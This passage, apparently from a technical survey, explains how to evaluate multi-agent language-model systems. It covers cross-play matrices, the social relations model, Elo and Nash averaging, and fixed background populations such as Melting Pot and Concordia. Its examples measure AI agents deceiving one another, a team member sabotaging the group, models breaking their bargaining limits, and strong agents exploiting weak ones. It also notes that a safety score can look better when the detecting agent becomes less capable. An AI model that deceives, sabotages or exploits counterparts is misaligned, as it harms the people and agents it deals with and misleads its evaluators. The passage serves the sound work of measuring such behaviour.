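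Discussion does not reliably bring a group up to its best member's level. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four different models discuss 100 problems from each of five benchmarks and then vote:

| Benchmark | Best member | Team | Team told which member is the expert on each problem | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
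| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those figures use the last column as the baseline, which assumes that a team always picks a correct member if it has one. Compared with the single best model, the teams were within 2 points on four benchmarks and clearly worse only on MATH-500, so the strongest member's score also predicts these results quite well.

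Groups wasted much more expertise in two survival exercises, in which members rank 15 items by usefulness. Pappu and colleagues gave only one agent the experts' reasoning. The teams' errors were 56% and 79% larger than that agent's, and telling the teams which agent was the expert did not help. Other members tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. In a related test, groups' rankings got only slightly worse when one member tried to sabotage them, perhaps because the groups diluted the saboteur's views in the same way. A group can therefore score well on resistance to sabotage even if no member detects the saboteur.

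The rules for communication also matter. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), each agent gets a score for its response to a problem and receives messages only from agents that scored higher. A mixed team in which only a third of the agents used the strongest model performed almost as well as a team that used only that model. But which model counts as strongest depends on the task used to rank them. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) ranks six models by their results on a question-answering benchmark, which puts the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the strong tier and GPT-5.6 Terra in the middle tier.

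When members work in sequence, the effects of several weak ones can multiply. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced members of a five-role software team with a weaker model. A weak engineer caused the project to fail, while weak members in other roles did less damage. With several weak members, the result was close to the product of their separate effects. For example, if one weak member cuts completion to 80% of normal and another cuts it to 70%, together they would cut it to about 56%, below the 70% expected if only the weakest member mattered.

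A weak tester lowered the completion rate but improved the team's measured efficiency, because the engineer spent less time debugging. A safety score based on how many problems agents report could similarly improve if the agent responsible for finding them became less capable.

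## Cross-play matrices: how to build and decompose them

When an agent scores badly with one counterpart, the cause may be the agent, the counterpart, or something particular to the two of them. A single pairing can't separate these causes, but a full table of pairings, called a cross-play matrix, largely can. The entry in row i and column j is agent i's score with counterpart j, so each row shows one agent's scores with every counterpart, and each column shows every agent's scores with one counterpart.

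### Filling the table

The tester starts by choosing the agents, and this choice limits what the matrix can show. To study the effect of capability, the tester needs several models at each capability level, from more than one developer, and a measure of capability that doesn't come from the test itself.

A cross-play matrix pairs every agent with every agent, including a copy of itself, in every role. Five models that can each buy or sell make 5 × 5 = 25 pairings, since A buying from B counts separately from B buying from A. Bergemann and colleagues ran all 25 in their bargaining tournament and had each pairing negotiate over the same 600 listings, so no model's average could be lower because it drew worse listings. For 200 of the listings, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right result was no deal.

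One conversation between agents A and B usually fills two cells. If the score counts an agent's deceptive statements, the conversation yields A's score with B and B's score with A, which may differ. A joint result, such as Bergemann and colleagues' deal rate, belongs to the pair. Entering it in both agents' rows would give each agent full credit or blame for it.

With the table full, the tester splits each score into parts:

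score(i, j) = mean + own effect(i) + counterpart effect(j) + pairing effect(i, j) + noise

The mean is the average of the whole table. An agent's own effect is its row average minus the mean. Its counterpart effect is its column average minus the mean, which measures how other agents' scores change when they are paired with it. The pairing effect is the remaining difference specific to the two agents, and noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pairing.

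This formula comes from psychology. According to Kenny's website (2021), he and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s as the social relations model and published it in a 1984 book chapter. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) illustrates it with Alan smiling at Debby. Alan may smile at everyone (an actor effect), everyone may smile at Debby (a partner effect), or Alan may smile at Debby in particular (a relationship effect). Researchers have applied the model to dogs, mice and countries as well as people. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites it as a reason to treat an agent's messages as depending on its particular partner as well as its assigned role.

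### A worked example

Suppose a tester counts deceptive statements per 100 messages for a strong model S, a middling model M and a weak model W. These numbers are invented:

| Scored agent | With S | With M | With W | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| M | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| W | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Column mean | 13.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 26.7 |

Self-play uses only the diagonal, where S scores 10, M 20 and W 40, so S looks safest. By row mean, M is safest at 20, and S and W tie at 30. When the counterpart is W, S is the worst of the three. Self-play understates S's deception and overstates W's because all three deceive S least and W most.

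S's own effect is 30 − 26.7 = 3.3, and W's counterpart effect is 43.3 − 26.7 = 16.7 before rounding. Together with the mean, they predict that S will make 46.7 deceptive statements with W. It makes 60, so the pairing effect is 13.3. The same calculation for every cell gives these pairing effects:

| Scored agent | With S | With M | With W |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −6.7 | −6.7 | +13.3 |
| M | +3.3 | +3.3 | −6.7 |
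| W | +3.3 | +3.3 | −6.7 |

Counterpart effects account for 70% of the variation in the table (measured by squared differences from the mean), pairing effects for 20% and own effects for 10%. A single published deception rate for one of these models would therefore reflect its counterpart more than the model itself.

W's counterpart effect is also a safety result about W. Other agents deceive W far more than they deceive S, so a company considering deploying W has reason to worry about how others will treat it. Kenny's model adds two correlations. Generalised reciprocity means that agents that deceive more than average are also deceived more than average. Dyadic reciprocity means that two particular agents are unusually deceptive towards each other, which could be a sign of retaliation. Because of dyadic reciprocity, two scores from the same conversation aren't independent evidence.

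The effects can be misleading without the raw cells. If S had scored 30 with W, its row would be identical to M's and the table would contain no pairing effects. The cell therefore departs from the pattern by 30 statements, but the formula gives only 13.3 because the unusual cell also raises S's row mean, W's column mean and the overall mean. For the same reason, S's own effect is higher than M's, although the two behave identically with the other two counterparts. Describing S as having a slightly above-average tendency to deceive would leave out the actual problem, that it deceives the weak model.

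Own and counterpart effects can make scores asymmetric even without a pairing effect, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. S scores 20 with M and M scores 10 with S, but own and counterpart effects alone would produce scores of 26.7 and 6.7, a difference in the same direction.

The usual design in psychology leaves out the diagonal because people do not meet copies of themselves. Language models can, but copies may behave oddly together because they share tendencies, so some testers will want to analyse self-play separately. Without the diagonal, the raw row means become 40 for S, 20 for M and 25 for W. S now looks much worse than W, but only because each average leaves out a different counterpart. Fitting the formula to the remaining six cells by least squares corrects for this, and S and W tie again. But the fit estimates five quantities (the mean, two own effects and two counterpart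 effects) from those six cells. That leaves almost no information for estimating pairing effects, so a real study would need more than three agents.

### Why each cell needs repeated runs

If a tester runs S with W once and gets 60, the surplus of 13.3 could come from a pairing effect, an unusually deceptive conversation, or both, and a single run can't separate them. Back and Kenny therefore require at least two observations of each pair. Runs of the same pairing differ only because of noise, so the variation between them shows how large an apparent pairing effect noise alone could produce.

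Two runs per cell make it possible to separate pairing effects from noise, but rarely with precision. Suppose the number of deceptive statements varies between runs of the same pairing with a standard deviation of 15. In a 3 × 3 table with one run per cell, the standard error of a pairing effect is then 10, so an effect of 13.3 could easily be chance. With 25 runs per cell, the standard error is 2, and an effect of 13.3 is very unlikely to be chance. Noise also inflates the total variation attributed to pairings. With one run per cell, a table with no true pairing effects would on average show more than twice as much apparent pairing variation as the example does.

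*GENSTRAT* (2026) estimates the strength of 12 language models in each of 50 games and measures how much a model's strength depends on the game. About half of the raw game-specific variation was noise. After subtracting the noise, the game-specific variation was about a third as large as the variation between the models' averages (0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.54). Leaving out one model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised that ratio to 0.65, presumably because its average was far from the others'. The same arithmetic applies when models are paired with opponents or partners instead of games, so a cross-play study that doesn't subtract the noise could overstate its pairing effects by a similar amount.

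Repeated runs should vary as real encounters do, with new goods to trade or new facts to lie about. Rerunning one scenario with a model's randomness switched off reproduces the same conversation and makes the noise appear to be zero.

Rare conduct takes the most runs to measure. Bergemann and colleagues report separately how often each model broke its own price limit and how often it induced its opponent to do so, which amounts to an own effect and a counterpart effect. On the 200 listings where no deal made sense, GPT-4.1 broke its limit as a seller in 2.3% of negotiations and o3 never did. That is 23 breaches in 1,000 negotiations for GPT-4.1, or four or five per buyer on average, and the count for a given buyer could easily be 2 or 8 by chance alone. The difference between GPT-4.1 and o3 is reliable, but 200 negotiations per pairing are too few to show which buyers GPT-4.1 is most vulnerable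 to.

### The average depends on who entered

A row mean weights every counterpart equally, so when testers choose which models to include, they also decide, often without noticing, how much each type of counterpart counts. If the pool in the example has three strong models like S and one weak one like W, S averages 22.5 and W averages 25, so S looks safer. With one strong model and two weak ones, S averages 43.3 and W averages 33.3, so W looks safer, even though neither model's behaviour has changed.

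The tester can calculate which agent is the better choice for a given mix of counterparts, rather than assume that the test pool is representative. S deceives each stronger counterpart 10 points less than W does, but deceives the weak one 20 points more, so S is the worse choice whenever weak counterparts make up more than a third of its encounters. This threshold doesn't depend on the mix used in testing, so anyone who knows roughly whom the agent will meet can apply it. M is at least as good a choice as S or W for any mix, because neither scores lower than M with any counterpart.

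Robert Axelrod's tournaments of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma are the classical case. They were round robins, and an entry's result came from its whole row of matches. The next table applies that method to three simple strategies, which each play ten rounds against the others and against a copy of themselves, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Strategy | Points against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Total, one of each | Total with a second tit-for-tat |
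|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 99 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 | 74 | 88 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Unconditional defection wins the small tournament, but adding a second copy of tit-for-tat makes tit-for-tat the winner and puts the defector last. Tit-for-tat's famous victories therefore depended on the strategies that others submitted as well as on its own merits. Its two wins, against different sets of entrants, are better evidence of those merits than either win alone.

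Tit-for-tat also never outscores its opponent in a match, since it defects only after the opponent has. Its point total is high because it plays many matches in which both players score well. If the table recorded wins instead of points, tit-for-tat could at best draw, and always-defect would be unbeaten. What the cells record can therefore matter as much as the choice of pool.

Recent tournaments add language models to the classical strategies. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses Axelrod's payoffs and repeats every pairing with 20 random seeds, enough to estimate the noise. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran seven round robins under different conditions. Four covered each combination of basic or advanced models and a 10% or 25% chance that the game would end after each round. Another raised that chance to 75%, one kept reintroducing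 a random player into the population, and one matched three companies' models against a single Bayesian algorithm. We can be more confident in a model that keeps its rank through such changes than in one that wins a single large tournament.

### What one Elo number leaves out

Elo ratings reduce the whole matrix to one number per agent. The predicted chance that one agent beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. In the formula, this means that, on a suitable scale, each agent's counterpart effect is the negative of its own effect, and all pairing effects are zero.

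The last assumption fails when the results form a cycle. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so all three have the same rating and Elo predicts a 50% chance in matches whose result is certain. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found a milder cycle among programs that play the board game Go. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one relying on a network that evaluates positions (the value network) and the other on a network that proposes moves (the policy network). The third was a program called Zen:

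| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column uses an extension by Balduzzi and colleagues that gives each agent a rating r and two further numbers, x and y. The prediction depends on

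rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

The term in brackets changes sign when the two agents swap places, as it must if one side's gain is the other's loss. It can represent a cycle, which no set of single ratings can. You can check whether a matrix needs this term by converting each win rate to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Elo fits the matrix exactly only if, for every three agents A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero.

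Some bargaining results pass a similar test. In Liang and Xu's results, averaged over both roles, Gemini-3-Pro scores 5.7 percentage points above an even split against GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 scores 3.7 points above an even split against Qwen3-Max. If one rating per model were enough, Gemini-3-Pro should score 9.4 points (5.7 + 3.7) above an even split against Qwen3-Max, and it scores 8.9. A single rating per model would describe these three models well once the roles are averaged, although it would not show how they differ between roles.

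A cyclic term wouldn't help with most safety scores, because both methods assume that one agent's win is the other's loss. That assumption fails for deception, since two agents can both lie constantly or both be honest. A safety evaluation therefore needs at least two numbers per agent, one for how much it deceives and one for how much others deceive it.

### Nash averaging

Adding copies of an agent changes both Elo ratings and plain averages. If a developer enters five nearly identical models, an agent that beats them rises in the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. The method treats the matrix as a game in which two players each choose a mix of agents and try to beat the other's mix. It finds a Nash equilibrium of this game, a mix that no other mix can beat on average, and scores each agent by its average result against that mix.

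If there are several equilibria, the method takes the most even one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that this choice is unique. In a two-player zero-sum game, any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and only one can be the most even. If the choice were not unique, the user would have to pick an equilibrium and could influence the ranking by doing so.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three agents in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. No agent is better than the others, and their plain averages are equal. Adding an exact copy of C changes the averages. B now beats two opponents and A loses to two, so B ranks first and A last. Nash averaging gives A and B a weight of one third each and splits C's third between the two copies, so all the agents still tie. When the method was applied to 20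 agents and 54 Atari video games, with the games treated as opponents, human players tied with the best programs, whereas programs had appeared to be ahead under earlier averages. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the difference to a collection of games skewed towards those that programs play well.

Equilibrium weights can hide unsafe behavior toward weak agents. When the agents have a clear order of strength, the equilibrium puts all the weight on the strongest, because any other team would lose to it. In the worked example, suppose S beats M and W more often than not. A tester who took the weights from those wins and applied them to the deception table would count only the column for S. S and M would score 10 and W would score 20. These scores would leave out S's 60 with W, even though weak counterparts most need protection from a deceptive agent.

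The tester could instead treat the counterparts as tasks, as Balduzzi and colleagues do with the Atari games. One imaginary player then picks agents to keep deception low, and the other picks counterparts to make it high. They settle on M facing W, which puts all the weight on W and gives scores of 60 for S, 30 for M and 40 for W. This is a reasonable worst-case test, but it doesn't measure behavior in ordinary use if the agent seldom meets such a weak counterpart. The same method puts all the weight at opposite ends of the table, depending on which game the tester gives the imaginary players.

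Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the user and requires an adversarial view of evaluation, which may not always be appropriate. The weights can also change abruptly. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the results moves the equilibrium from an even mix of two agents to only one of them. The guarantee that adding copies won't change the ratings covers zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that an extension of Nash averaging to other games loses this guarantee, and proposes a different rating that restores it.

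A tester mainly worried about duplicates can group near-identical models and give each group equal weight in the average. This method is cruder than Nash averaging, but readers can see the weights and dispute them.

### Why a regression cannot isolate the capability gap

Once the matrix is full, a natural next step is to ask whether deception rises with the capability gap. A tester might give each model a capability level C and fit

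score(i, j) = a + b × Cᵢ + c × Cⱼ + d × (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)

hoping that b will capture the agent's own capability, c the counterpart's and d the gap. No amount of data can determine all three. The gap is simply the difference between the other two quantities, so the equation reduces to

score(i, j) = a + (b + d) × Cᵢ + (c − d) × Cⱼ

and the data fix only b + d and c − d. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity.

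If S, M and W in the worked example have capability levels of 3, 2 and 1, the best-fitting equation has a slope of 0 for the agent's own capability and −15 for the counterpart's. One researcher could report that only the counterpart's capability matters (b = 0, c = −15, d = 0). Another could report that each level of the gap adds 15 deceptive statements and that each level of the agent's own capability, at a given gap, removes 15 (b = −15, c = 0, d = 15). The two accounts make the same prediction for every pairing, even though they sound like opposing theories of deception.

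The gap can have its own effect only if that effect isn't linear. For example, deception might jump once the gap reaches two levels. Only S with W has a gap that large, and adding 30 statements to that cell, on top of the own and counterpart effects, reproduces the example exactly. The product of the two capability levels, another common interaction term, accounts for only about 56% of the pairing variation here because it has the same value whether a strong agent faces a weak one or a weak agent faces a strong one.

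Because the jump rests on one cell, its perfect fit doesn't show why S deceives W. S might do so because W is much weaker, or because of a quirk of these two models unrelated to ability. To attribute the jump to the difference in ability, the tester would need to find the same jump in most pairings of several strong models with several weak ones.

Bargaining over a fixed amount raises a further problem. If the buyer gets 60% of the surplus, the seller gets 40%, so the seller's score adds no information. Averaged over both roles, each agent's counterpart effect is exactly its own effect with the sign reversed. Capability can then influence the split only through a gap effect, because two equally capable agents average 50% each whatever their level. A score based only on shares therefore cannot distinguish exploiting weak counterparts from resisting strong ones. Adding a measure that is not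 a share of a fixed total helps, such as the total gain the agents found, which Zhang and colleagues also measured, or a count of false claims or threats.

### Published matrices

Several recent studies of language models have run full matrices, but few have split them into the parts of the formula. *The Illusion of Rationality* had six models play every opponent 20 times in each role. In its ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if they cannot agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 units as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, which *The Illusion of Rationality* takes as a sign of dominance over a weaker model. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro generally got more than other proposers. The paper reports the average payoff for every pairing but does not estimate own, counterpart or pairing effects. Readers would have to calculate these from the table to learn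 whether GPT-4.1 mini did worse than the two models' averages would predict.

The calculation is possible for the three flagship models in Liang and Xu's results because all nine buyer's shares are available (one is inferred from averages). The seller's model accounts for 67% of the variation, the buyer's for 32% and pairing effects for 1%. The largest pairing effect is 2.6 percentage points, for Qwen3-Max bargaining with itself. Two numbers per model, one as buyer and one as seller, therefore reproduce the table closely, and Qwen3-Max makes large concessions as a seller to all three buyers.

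For GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, pairing effects account for about 9% of the variation. When GPT-5.2 buys from GPT-5-mini, it gets 1.9 points more than the own and counterpart effects predict. This would be consistent with a strong buyer taking special advantage of a weak seller, but the effect is small, and checking whether it exceeds the noise would require results from the individual negotiations.

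Liang and Xu published a formal test of additivity, but for a different question. They checked whether capability, patience, private information and the choice of first proposer affect results separately or in combination. Adding all the combinations explained at most 1.3 percentage points more of the variation. The test supports simple models of bargaining in general, but it has no term for the combination of buyer and seller.

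Cooperation in repeated games may be much less additive. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's 12 pairings of different models, the three larger models always cooperated with one another, but there was almost no cooperation in pairings that included Llama-3-8B. An additive model with a separate effect for each player can reproduce those 12 results, but it then predicts a cooperation rate close to −100% for Llama-3-8B playing itself, which is impossible. The actual rate was about 2%, so the matrix needs pairing effects once it includes self-play. Affonso's cross-play matrix is large enough to test for such patterns more widely, though with only five trials per cell, the result for any one pairing is noisy. These results suggest that row averages may summarize bargaining shares fairly well but cooperation rates poorly.

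### What a full matrix costs

The number of cells grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten models make 100 ordered pairings and 30 make 900. Bergemann and colleagues ran 600 negotiations per pairing, so five models required 15,000 negotiations, and 30 would require 540,000. Adding an eleventh model to a matrix of ten takes 21 new pairings, and each later model takes more, so a matrix becomes harder to keep up to date as it grows. The number of combinations grows faster for larger groups. If a group can include copies of the same model, ten models can form 55 different pairs but 715 different groups of four.

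A tester who wants only own and counterpart effects can leave many cells empty. For 30 models there are 59 quantities to estimate, including the mean, and a well-spread sample of the 900 pairings is enough if pairing effects are small. A pilot matrix of five or six models, with each pairing run many times, can show whether those effects are small. If they are large, the score for an untested pairing remains unknown, and that pairing may be the important one, as S with W is in the example.

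Back and Kenny describe another way to reduce the number of pairings, the block design, which splits participants into two groups and pairs each participant only with members of the other group. Thirty scored agents and five counterparts then need 150 pairings instead of 900. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a small block design to test how well language models anticipate an opponent. Its main comparisons cross two roles with three programmed opponents, which differ in how many steps they reason about the other player. Because the opponents are variants of one program, researchers can vary the depth of reasoning without also changing the developer and training, as they would by swapping one language model for another.

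## Fixed background populations

A background population is the cheapest way to make scores comparable, because a new model has to meet only that fixed set of counterparts. Researchers call the agents under test the focal population. In the terms of the cross-play formula, agent i's average score against a background population B is

score(i, B) = mean + own effect(i) + average counterpart effect of B + average pairing effect of i with B

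The counterpart effect of B is the same for every scored agent, so it cancels when a tester compares two of them, but the pairing effects remain. An agent that is unusually deceptive towards the agents in B will look worse than it would with other counterparts.

### Melting Pot

This design took its modern form in Melting Pot, a test suite for agents that learn by trial and error. Leibo and colleagues define a test scenario as a substrate combined with a background population. The substrate is the game world, with its map, objects and rules. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the background population during the test, when they can no longer learn. In the substrate called Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, which grow poorly if the river gets too dirty. Agents that learned to share the cleaning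 with familiar partners may be tested with unfamiliar ones that never clean.

The background agents, or bots, are also trained with reinforcement learning. The designer chooses a behaviour and rewards a bot for it. When no single reward would produce the behaviour, Leibo and colleagues trained several simple behaviours and chained them together with short programs. One of their Clean Up bots cleans only if other players are cleaning. They then ran each candidate with other fixed bots for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that did not behave as intended. A tester can therefore specify a bot's disposition quite precisely, but its skill depends on how well the training went.

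The two populations can mix in different proportions. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or will soon make up most of the traffic. In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents, and the usual question is whether a newcomer can pick up local conventions. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present.

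Only visitor mode comes close to holding the counterparts fixed. In an eight-player game with one focal agent, every scored agent meets the same seven bots. In resident mode, with six focal agents and two bots, each focal agent has five partners from its own population, so the score mostly measures self-play. Two models can therefore get different resident scores because their copies treat each other differently, even if both models treat the bots alike.

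A further mode, universalisation, uses no background agents and fills every player slot with copies of one policy. It exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work. In a game about running chemical reactions, one learning method did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but badly under universalisation, because some of its agents had specialised.

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

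### What happens to the counterparts

Melting Pot's main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal agents. It measures how well those agents do for themselves, so it is not a safety score. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose secondary measures, including the average reward of the background agents. Suppose two agents, A and B, each visit a group of seven bots (the numbers are invented):

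| Visitor | Visitor's return | Average return of the seven bots |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 9 |

A and B tie on the main score, but the bots earn 42 points less in total when B visits than when A does. Because the bots follow the same rules in both cases, the visitor must have caused the difference. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that such losses may indicate how an agent would affect people. They also explain that a single total for all players would not work across the whole suite, because it is always zero in zero-sum games.

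In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, the two measures favoured different agents. They trained three kinds of learner in an ordinary version, which maximised its own reward, and a "prosocial" version, which maximised the average reward of all players. The prosocial agents got lower focal scores overall, so they would rank lower if a tester published only that score. In some games they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them. But background agents earned more on average when the visitors were prosocial.

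A low background return can reflect a visitor's lack of skill rather than an intent to harm. In the cooking and chemistry games, which need close teamwork, prosocial visitors did not raise the bots' returns. They had never learned the task properly, so they were poor partners.

Another secondary measure, one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), shows how evenly the background agents' earnings are spread. If four bots earn 20 points each, the result is 1. If they earn 50, 10, 10 and 10, it is about 0.63. In a version of the game of chicken, prosocial visitors greatly raised the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because only some of the bots found a prosocial partner to take advantage of.

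### The Concordia contest

A 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference applied the same design to language agents. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents act by writing plain text, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens as a result.

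The five substrates were haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and a reality show built on games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the strike, wages rise if enough workers join, but each worker earns more that day by staying at work. The organisers wrote the background players to resemble familiar human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and conditional cooperators.

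Every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants supplied only the scaffolding, the code around the model that handles memory, calculations and prompts. The rankings therefore compare ways of using one model, and do not measure how an agent would treat a counterpart that runs on a weaker model.

An agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest values possible in each scenario. Smith and colleagues treat this as a measure of cooperation because they designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. This reasoning is weaker for the remaining scenarios, which included uncooperative background players, and for any scenario where an agent could exploit its counterpart. The published rankings use only the focal agents' returns, so readers can't tell from them whether an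 agent did well at others' expense.

The agents averaged 0.426 on the held-out scenarios. They scored close to 0.9 in one scenario, but the expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of the following that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents reliably beat the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". The best agents differed from it mainly in being better at persuasion.

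Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest the agents may have overfitted to the development scenarios. Unfamiliar partners were probably part of the reason, but the evaluation also changed the setting of each story and the number of players. To measure the effect of new partners alone, a tester would have to keep the scenario the same and replace only the background players.

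The clearest evidence that partners matter comes from the last stage, in which the five best agents and the baseline played one another:

| Agent | Elo in the evaluation phase (rank of 26) | Elo in final cross-play (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
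| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The top five were within 26 points of one another in the evaluation phase. On the Elo scale, a lead of 26 points means a 54% chance of winning, so their order could easily be noise. MegaMind's fall from 111 points above the baseline to 26 points below it is less likely to be noise. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter whoever it faced, and these may have worked better against the organisers' players than against rival entries. But the size of the fall depends on the ranking method. When Smith and colleagues applied three voting rules to the same cross-play results, MegaMind came fourth and the baseline last under all three.

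### Four kinds of counterpart

A background population can consist of scripts, frozen language models, agents saved at different stages of training, or people. Scripts are the cheapest and most stable. Affonso used 13 of them for the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, "gradual", which punishes defection with longer and longer runs of defection, and "soft majority", which cooperates if the other player has cooperated more than half the time. His frontier models played only against scripts because they cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial as the other models.

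A scripted opponent follows the same rule against every model, but its moves can depend on what the model does. Affonso's statement that the opponent's behaviour is identical for every model is therefore true of a script that always defects, but not of grim trigger, which cooperates for all ten rounds with a model that never defects and for only one round with a model that defects at the start. The choice of scripts also determines how much each rule counts in the average. By Affonso's descriptions, "mirror" and tit-for-tat both copy the opponent's last move, so that rule counts at least twice.

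Scripted agents are least useful for testing conversation, because they cannot notice an inconsistency, ask an awkward question or persuade a model to break its instructions. The scripted scouts in Anthropic's lie-detection experiment could be used to test whether a listener was gullible, but they gave it no chance to deceive anyone who could catch it.

Frozen open-weight models can converse, and because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define the model, a tester can keep a copy and run it unchanged for years. The three copies of Gemma 4 31B that listened to warnings in Casey and colleagues' death-room game are a small population of this kind. To keep the counterpart's behaviour fixed, the tester must also keep the prompts, the scaffolding and the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. A tester cannot use a frozen model to learn how an agent behaves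 towards anyone more capable than that model. Smith and colleagues also report that Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce any relevant output, which made it an unreliable conversation partner.

A tester can vary skill while keeping most other things the same by saving copies of one agent, called checkpoints, at different points in its training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used checkpoints as training partners in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, in a method they call fictitious co-play. The agents played a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup and share the reward equally. The researchers trained 32 agents in self-play from different random starting points, so that they would settle on different conventions, and kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 versions, none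 of which could adapt to it.

Strouse and colleagues compared it with an agent that had trained only with the 32 finished versions. The table gives average deliveries with partners that neither agent had met:

| Trained with | Model of a human player | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners at three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

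The experiment was about training, but it also shows how much a test result can depend on the skill of the background population. The first agent delivered about 60% more soup than the second with varied self-play partners, who were mostly competent, and more than eight times as much with untrained partners. An average over both groups would hide the second agent's near-total failure with weak partners.

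Researchers have to judge how weak the weakest partner should be. Fictitious partners that act almost at random may be irrelevant if no real partner is that bad. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skill, so it uses checkpoints that reach 35%, 70% and 100% of the best checkpoint's reward.

Checkpoints are harder to use with language models because developers seldom release them. Testers can substitute older models from the same developer, but these can differ in disposition as well as skill. For example, a tester who used GPT-4o Mini as the weak tier and GPT-5 Nano as the strong tier would mostly be comparing a model that often cooperates with one that almost always defects.

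People are the most relevant counterparts for an agent that will deal with people, but they can't be held fixed because they learn the game and get tired as they play. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants online, had each play with agents from every training method, and randomised the order to spread these effects evenly. Participants scored higher with the co-play agent than with the alternatives and preferred it as a partner.

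Because human sessions are expensive, Strouse and colleagues first tried their agents with artificial partners to choose which ones to test with people. One partner was the human-player model listed in the table, which was trained to imitate recorded games. Such a model can play any number of identical sessions. But the recordings covered only five games in each of five kitchens, and half of the data was used for a different model. An imitator has little basis for responding when a partner does something that nobody in its recordings did, so it would poorly predict how people react to being deceived or threatened.

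### When the background population ages

A frozen population stays equally capable while the models under test improve. A test that began between equals thus gradually becomes a test of how strong agents treat weak ones. Suppose every model from one developer makes 5 deceptive statements per 100 messages with counterparts at its own level or above, and 10 more for each level by which it exceeds the counterpart. Each year's model is one level more capable than the last:

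| Model | Capability level | Score with counterparts frozen at level 3 | Score with counterparts at the model's own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Year 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

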